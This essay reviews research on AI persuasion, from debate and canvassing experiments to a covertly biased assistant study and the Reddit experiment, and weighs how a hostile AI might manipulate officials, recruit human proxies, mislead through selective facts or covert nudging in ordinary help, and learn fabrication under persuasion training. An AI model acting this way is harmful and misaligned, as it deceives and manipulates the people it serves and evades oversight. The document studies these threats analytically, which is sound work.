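Evolution presumably made people better at both persuading and resisting persuasion, but it hardly selected for the ability to prove theorems. If it has already brought the best human persuaders close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, an AI has less room to surpass them than it has to surpass the best mathematicians.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "headroom" to mean the room to do a task better than humans do. Noughts and crosses has none against a careful person, who already plays perfectly. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the tasks that matter, but considers the question open. In one future she describes, people soon become resistant to much better advertisements, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, so little changes.

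However, selection can improve a skill only as far as the body allows. Cheetahs have been under strong selection for speed, but a car can still outrun them. A human persuader has one lifetime of experience, forgets most of what people say and can hold only one or two conversations at once. Grace expects room for improvement on tasks where humans use very inefficient methods. Arithmetic before calculators was one, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads. Keeping track of what a hundred officials want, fear and have promised one another looks like a similar task. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded experts in text conversations, so the experts cannot have been at the limit of persuasion in that setting.

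The argument applies mainly to the modest version, which requires an AI clearly better than Clinton or Zhou at what they did well. It does little to weaken the strong version, which depends on methods no human has tried.

### How far ahead an AI could plan

A hostile AI might need a long chain of people to react as it expects. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody yet knows whether the whole brain does, but if it does, even a superintelligence might be unable to control a person precisely over the long term.

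Suppose a plan needs ten people to react as predicted, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The plan then works only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). But an AI that watches the results can adjust. If it has a second, equally good approach for anyone who does not respond to the first, the chance of failing with each person falls to 1 per cent, and the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that the two approaches fail independently and that nobody raises the alarm after the first one fails.

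The AI would have to stay in touch with people to make these corrections. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wanted once the controller loses contact with it. Another adds that people who can react faster than the controller may be able to cancel out its interference. An assistant that someone consults every day has the contact it needs, unlike a stranger who gets one chance to speak. Unpredictability counts against the strong version, especially the idea that an AI could show someone a carefully chosen message and rely on the effects for months. It hardly affects the modest version, since successful politicians can't predict exactly what their allies will do either, and they change their plans as they go.

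### Learning from slow and noisy results

Tadepalli contrasts checkable tasks with "fuzzy" ones, whose results are hard to evaluate, and counts persuasion as fuzzy. A computer can check a proof in moments, but it is harder to tell whether persuasion worked, because someone who does what a persuader asked may have planned to do it anyway, and someone who refuses may change their mind a month later.

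Even when the result is clear, small improvements are hard to detect. If 10 per cent of people act on one message and 11 per cent on a slightly better one, a test needs about 15,000 people per message to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Campaigns have had this problem. Before Kalla and Broockman's new studies, the eight experiments on personal contact close to a general election gave an average effect of minus 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so after decades of canvassing, professionals could not be sure whether it won or lost them votes. Linch likewise thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

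Training a model to persuade works to some extent. Simon reports that in one large study, it made more difference than using a bigger model. But that study measured people's attitudes right after a conversation, so a model trained on such results may become very good at winning arguments without learning how to keep a conspirator loyal for two years.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle for researchers than it would be for an AI with hundreds of millions of users. People also learn to persuade without controlled trials. A confidence trickster may become very good after a few hundred victims, and a superintelligence should be able to learn at least as efficiently. For the modest version, slow feedback is mainly a reason to expect superhuman persuasion later than superhuman mathematics. It is a more serious problem for the strong version, because an AI can learn the methods of Clinton and Zhou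 from books but would probably have to experiment on people to find a cognitive exploit that nobody has discovered.

### Intelligence and power

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence reliably overcomes other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far short of control over them. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and an AI may have little of these.

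Much of what looks like the power of human intelligence comes from society. In Grace's example, a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from overseas. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would still need a society to work with, and the people in it could decide how much to let the AI do.

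Proponents can reply that IQ tests do not measure skill with people, which a superintelligence has by definition, and that humans are too alike for comparisons among them to reveal much about a superintelligence. Grace answers that the gap between mediocre and excellent humans is often large, as it is in chess. This is a fair point about ability, but even the cleverest person has only one body and competes with rivals who are nearly as clever. Grace herself thinks that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over.

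An AI could also use manipulation to get the advantages it lacks. In one of Grace's scenarios, AIs have no property or votes and people treat them with suspicion, but they pose a constant risk of talking someone into handing them power, for instance by claiming to be an oppressed minority. But persuasion often depends on standing and allies, as Zhou's did. A vastly superior AI might manage without them at first. The argument is therefore strongest against the modest version, in which the AI is only somewhat better than the best humans and may start with far fewer advantages than they had.

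### From a conversation to a society

Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. The saving is limited because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the AI's words cost almost nothing.

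Mercier likewise argues that another thousand propaganda articles on a subject would make little difference, because the internet already holds far more than anyone will read. An AI could tailor its arguments to each reader, but much persuasion spreads from person to person, and an argument that appeals to only one woman is little help when she tries to convince her neighbours. When large numbers of people change their minds, as many have about gay marriage over the past 40 years, they usually do so after years of discussion with family, friends and colleagues.

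Mercier concedes that private conversation is powerful. He assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. But in 2024 Mercier could not see how this could be done on a large scale, because people do not have the time. Hundreds of millions of people now spend some time with a chatbot every week. But most of them want help with their own affairs and might soon tire of an assistant that kept bringing up politics.

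Simon's obstacles are therefore a strong objection to a plan to convert the public, but a much weaker one to a plan to influence a few dozen people who already rely on the AI for advice. The modest version can work with that few people if they hold the right positions. Even then, a general under the AI's influence can do little unless his soldiers obey him, and most of them will never have discussed a coup with the AI.

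## Can AI out-persuade the best humans, and by how much more?

The modest version of the argument needs an AI that is clearly more persuasive than the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues have come closest to testing whether one exists. In four experiments, which they first reported in June 2026 and updated in November, AI systems competed against members of the public, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat every group of humans until the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the humans did.

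### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A persuader's effect is the extra movement towards that position, in percentage points, compared with the control group. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

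The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to argue from facts and evidence. The human persuaders in Study 1 were random laypeople, laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The debaters had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised on real participants, and they could win bonuses of £1,000.

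AI beat the random laypeople by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the laypeople, which was about 3.6 points. AI's lead over the debaters rises to 6.0 points if we count only the AI conversations in the same study. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

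These averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with the AI average of 13.9. The method pulls each person's result towards their group's average, because somebody with twenty conversations may do well by luck. Without this adjustment, three people appeared to beat AI by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results.

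The human persuaders also differed very little from one another. Within a group, the standard deviation of their true effects was only about 0.7 points. Perhaps nobody can persuade a stranger much more than these debaters did by typing for 15 minutes, or perhaps the task leaves out what makes someone a great persuader, such as reputation, timing and the ability to read a face. In either case, beating these debaters does not show that AI would beat Clinton or Zhou at what they did. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators, salespeople, politicians or people the participants already knew and trusted might do better than their debaters. Linch puts the AI systems of mid-2026 somewhere between expert and peak human level in experiments like these.

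### Why slowing the AI down cost it its lead

In Study 2, 43 of the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Their effect rose by one point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. They still had the best result of any human group, 9.7 points above the control group, but AI in the same study was 4.1 points ahead of them.

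The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to roughly match the human debaters. In Study 1, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. In Study 2, some participants talked to an AI whose replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

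The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 for a coached debater. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to count fact-checkable claims, and found about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and humans.

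Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The speed and length limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the researchers changed the AI's speed and length rather than the number of claims alone, so people may have responded to something else that changed as well.

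A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the AI argued no better per word than a well-prepared human, so its advantage may be small where volume does not help. Speech in a meeting is far slower than 294 words a second, and a busy minister may stop reading after the first paragraph. The participants were also paid to take the survey, so they had more reason than most people to read long replies about British policy.

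Proponents can answer that a superintelligence would keep its speed because its opponents could not take it away. This seems right but incomplete. The handicap was also harsher than it looks, because a timer imposed the 92-second wait without giving the models more time to think. A superintelligence could spend that wait comparing thousands of possible replies. The restricted models were also told to argue by supplying information, which is an odd method for messages limited to 55 words. So they tied while using a method that suited them badly, and a cleverer AI might write much better short messages.

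How much more persuasive AI could be than the best humans depends partly on why extra claims persuade people, which is unclear from the experiments. If each claim just makes the case slightly more convincing, any persuader will soon reach the limit of what people are willing to read. If a longer list is instead more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, an AI that understood the listener could go straight to that argument, and a superintelligence might have much room to improve. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, but that would work best on those who don't examine the arguments and badly on an official whose job is to do so.

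The participants hardly examined the persuaders' claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This counts against Mercier's view but doesn't refute it, because few people have any prior belief about the cost of a particular housing scheme that they could check a claim against.

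### Fundraisers, small sums and fading effects

Debaters are used to persuading judges, so Study 3 tested 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. Half had held at least roughly 10,000 canvassing conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. AI beat them by 5.9 points.

Study 4 tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7p more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those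 who gave.

Linch thinks Hackenburg and colleagues substantially overstate this result, because the canvassers were asking only for fractions of a pound. AppcoUK's earlier campaigns for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. People may give away 21p of a small windfall because they like the person they have been chatting to, but think much harder about giving £36. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, though the AI was limited to text too. The result still adds to the attitude studies, because effects on attitudes may not carry over to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured petition signing, found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

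Most of the effect on attitudes later disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the first three studies, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation study received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

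If an AI talks to someone every day, the effect of one conversation doesn't need to last ten months. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and an earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a human or AI persuader. The persuader secretly had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

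In 67.5 per cent of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was pushing, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. The gap was wider when the persuader was pushing a wrong answer (45.7 per cent against 35.4). But Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues think people became less willing to follow the AI once it had proved unreliable. This would hinder an AI that lied constantly, but the quiz did not test one that lied only about the few decisions that mattered.

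### From parity to a lead

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09. Because that range includes zero, the studies showed no detectable difference.

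This average is mostly outdated, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections. Results varied considerably between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the model, topic and format together, AI did relatively better in live conversation, but they warn that this pattern may be noise because the analysis had so many factors and only twelve results.

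Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence about conversation in a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so studies of single messages had missed much of AI's ability to persuade.

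### Size, training and instructions

The first large test of whether bigger models are more persuasive suggested that persuasiveness rises only slowly with size. Had it risen quickly, we could expect future systems to be far more persuasive without anybody trying to make them so. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and showed them to some of the experiment's 25,982 participants. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but the best commercial models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

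Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they reliably wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic, which some small models failed to do. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, size made no significant difference. The best models already met this standard every time, so the researchers predicted that the persuasive effect of single messages from larger models would soon level off at about 12 points. They noted that models trained specifically to persuade might go higher.

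The 2025 experiments tested that kind of training and several other ways of making a model more persuasive in conversation. Their effects differed considerably in size.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models more accurate, given identical further training |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
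| A second AI choosing the best reply (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 62 per cent of claims accurate instead of 78, for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | Not given |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. This change raised persuasion by more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundred times more computing power. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Among models with the companies' own post-training, size had no reliable effect on persuasion.

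The researchers trained a second AI on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second AI picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. A hostile AI could test and select its replies in the same way without anybody's help, but this experiment suggests that doing so adds little if the drafts all follow the same approach.

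Personalisation added at most one point with any of the methods tested, which is surprising because many accounts of superhuman persuasion imagine an AI that finds each person's weak point. However, the models had only a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some conditions, nine facts such as age and party. A friend knows far more, and so would an AI with access to years of private messages. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the effectiveness of crude targeting by age and party, which is what most campaigns do, than against that of persuasion based on a detailed model of one official.

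Models told to use methods that psychologists and campaigners recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or deep canvassing (sympathetic conversation about personal experience), were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in their experiments. They estimated an effect of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

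### Persuasion and accuracy

That most persuasive combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The models probably did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model arguing at great length may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material.

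If so, a superintelligence would have less of this problem, because it would know more facts that supported its case. It could mislead people by choosing which facts to present, like the adviser who chose the safety test, and a fact-checker would find nothing false.

Training that rewards only persuasion can also push a model towards lying. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models that learned by trial and error to change the beliefs of simulated listeners. Their success rose sharply, and so did their use of invented facts. In one set of tests against a stubborn listener, a model went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six. It also picked up phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which would make most people suspicious. The models learned what works on simulated listeners, and the experiments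 with real people give little reason to think that fabrication works as well on humans.

### How much further could it go?

One way to estimate how much more persuasive AI could become is to extrapolate from the effect of computing power. If each tenfold increase kept adding 1.6 points, a model with a million times more computing power would gain about 9.5 points, bringing the 2026 models' 13.9 points to roughly 23. An AI that could move public opinion this far could decide many elections if people would talk to it for long enough, but it would still fail to convince a large share of its listeners.

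A forecast based on the number of claims is even less dramatic. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of about 4 points. If that relation held, tripling the number again would add about 4 more, but the listener would have to take in some 110 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. AI's main advantage in these conversations, the number of claims it makes, may therefore be close to its limit. To become much more persuasive, an AI would need something else, such as better judgement about which claims to make or a listener who already trusts it.

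Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because small changes in the method give very different answers. The simplest line through the 2024 results on single messages implies that a tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve in the version published in 2025 implies a gain of less than one point for a tenfold increase from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion. The effect of scale is even less certain for models that companies post-trained themselves. For these, the confidence interval for each tenfold increase in computing power runs from −1.2 to 1.9 points. Over a millionfold increase, that becomes a range from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 11.

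Past forecasts have gone wrong in both directions. The 12-point ceiling for single messages would have been too low as a limit on AI persuasion in general, because within about a year conversation and better training raised the estimate to 15.9 points. A forecast based on model size would have ranked GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 above the smaller GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than either. Hackenburg and colleagues expected persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future, but noted that some theories of communication set hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

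The curves must also flatten because the scale has a maximum. A person who starts at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points, however good the persuader is. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial support for the position was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose support was fairly high. The lack of room may explain part of this difference. A flat curve could therefore mean that people can't be influenced any further, or just that they have reached the end of the scale.

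An average also doesn't show how the effect varies from person to person, which matters a good deal to a hostile AI. An effect of 14 points could mean that everybody moved by 14, or that one person in seven moved by 100 and the rest not at all. A politician trying to win an election might not mind which, but an AI looking for a few human proxies would much prefer the second, especially if it could tell in advance which people would move.

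Extending these curves helps most in judging the modest version, at least when the AI uses ordinary arguments on people who barely know it. In that setting, the results suggest that AI is already more persuasive than skilled humans and may improve moderately. Like the campaign experiments, they provide almost no evidence about the strong version, because the models used methods that people already knew.

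## Does persuasion measured in studies work outside them?

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to an AI, and usually measured their opinions a few minutes later. A hostile AI would need people to act on what it told them, sometimes long after the conversation, and it would often have to reach people who had not agreed to listen. Several studies show that AI can get people to act and that some of its effects last for months. Getting the attention of people who have not agreed to listen has proved much harder.

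### Signatures, votes and conspiracy theories

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to get some participants to sign a real petition, for instance against facial recognition or for the protection of trees, without revealing this aim. The average conversation took seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. In the first experiment, people the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

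Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue had one of the largest effects on opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches in the second experiment. An AI that could combine all the approaches, including emotional appeals and requests for increasingly firm commitments, raised signing by 23.7 points.

The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. A hostile AI might therefore not have to convert anyone if it could find people already inclined to do what it wanted. But signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether a short conversation could get an engineer to leak a file.

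AI can also change what voters think of candidates during a real election campaign. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). According to the news site ForkLog, nearly 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland rated a candidate before and after talking to a chatbot. Simon reports that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements did, and that they persuaded people mostly through relevant facts and evidence. This is impressive given how little Kalla and Broockman's canvassers achieved close to general elections, but people's ratings straight after a conversation may be a poor guide to how they vote.

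*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence that the effects can last. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a conversation of about eight minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with the AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27 per cent of those who heard the counterarguments ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. When the researchers followed up after ten days and two months, they found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

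In 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public data. The researchers say their corrected results have the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size as the originals. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding is therefore probably sound, even if some of the figures change.

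These effects lasted, whereas most of the effect on opinions about British policy had gone after ten months. This may be only because the follow-up for these effects was much shorter. It may also matter that the AI was answering specific evidence. Someone who learns why a photograph does not show what they thought it did has a reason to keep doubting it, whereas the next news story can easily change a mild opinion about housing.

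A hostile AI would more often want to spread false beliefs than to remove them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it. However, later corrections reversed the effect, and people whom the AI had misled hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts, so a hostile AI might not be able to rely on the people it convinces to spread its falsehoods.

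### The missing effects of 2026

Tadepalli accepts that AI is very persuasive in studies but argues that there is no evidence of this outside them. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology, so if it worked as well there, we should be able to see the results.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

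This is good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a small one. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could hide a one-point effect in the other. An AI-generated advertisement is also quite different from a conversation with an AI, and may just be an ordinary advertisement that cost less to make.

Foreign influence operations have done no better. In 2024, OpenAI began reporting on covert operations that used ChatGPT and were run from countries including Russia, China and Iran. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, so it may have missed some better ones, but an operation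 that changed millions of minds would be hard to overlook.

Better writing alone does not seem to help much either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when the petition site Change.org gave its users a "write with AI" tool. The petitions changed, but they did no better. An improved petition still needs people to read it, whereas the participants in the petition experiments were already talking to the AI.

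Tadepalli's explanation for all this is that people in studies have agreed to long conversations full of information, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get voters to listen before they close the door.

### A million text messages

Text messaging is a fairer test than advertising, because the AI can hold a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters before the midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used it in his campaign even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

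Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If an AI ran a campaign like this and texted 1,000,000 voters, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged that long. Suppose it asked the people who stayed to sign a petition and raised the rate of signing by 19 points, roughly as in the second petition experiment. It would gain about 320 to 650 signatures. If all million voters talked to it and responded as the paid participants did, it would gain 190,000.

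This calculation assumes that voters who stay are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that the AI has no effect on anyone who leaves earlier. The second assumption probably underestimates the AI's effect, since the conversations in the petition experiments took only seven minutes. But even if the AI had the full effect on everyone who replied, it would gain only about 3,200 signatures.

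Other campaigns may get more replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, says that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 5,000 to 20,000 people out of a million would exchange ten or more texts, which would yield about 950 to 3,800 extra signatures. The firm has an interest in quoting high figures, and its own totals are less impressive, at 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million messages.

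Greater persuasiveness would not help such a campaign much. If 1,700 to 3,400 people stayed in the conversation, an AI that persuaded all of them would get at most 3,400 signatures. Getting ten times as many people to stay would add more signatures than making the AI perfectly persuasive.

However, getting somebody to reply is also a kind of persuasion, and these campaigns have hardly tested AI's ability to do it. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. The low reply rates therefore reflect how well people get voters' attention by text. An AI that knew what each voter was worried about that week might do better, though many voters would still ignore any message from an unknown number.

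### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

People who use an assistant every day already give it their attention, so a hostile AI might persuade them more effectively by slipping its arguments into ordinary help. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

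The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

Much of the difference arose because the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the participants with the biased assistant had come across it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. The assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent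 of conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did hear the assistant's arguments, which is twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are much weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effects probably also faded. Among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, the effect was nearly three times the average, although these people may have differed in other ways.

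An assistant could argue more often and more forcefully to have more influence, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and there was no detectable loss of trust in the biased assistant or drop in its use during the study.

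A company that wanted to influence its users could do more than the researchers, who changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade. When they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to favour it, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. The covert instruction worked much better here because every participant was discussing social media.

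### Fraud and the Reddit experiment

Fraudsters can profit from reply rates that would be too low to matter in an election. If they reach the same 1,700 to 3,400 people out of a million, and one in a hundred of these loses £5,000, they collect £85,000 to £170,000 even though nearly everyone ignored the message. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, mostly from fraud. This total gives a sense of how much deception can earn, but not of how much AI adds, because it includes crimes committed without AI.

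Impersonation also solves the problem of attention, because people listen to their colleagues. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other staff. The criminals only had to make an unusual request look like an instruction from someone entitled to give it, rather than persuade the employee that sending money to strangers was a good idea.

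A hostile AI could raise money through fraud and use it to pay people who would never have fallen for the fraud. But a fraudster can take money from anyone who responds, whereas an AI that needs a particular laboratory's help has far fewer people to try. If 99.9 per cent of people would refuse, a fraudster who contacted a million would still find about a thousand victims, but the AI might have only a dozen people to ask.

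The most striking evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study comes from a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit. The researchers used AI accounts to argue on r/ChangeMyView, where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts did better than about 98 per cent of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had put written arguments by GPT-4o, which Linch says the Zurich accounts used, at only about the 78th percentile for the same forum.

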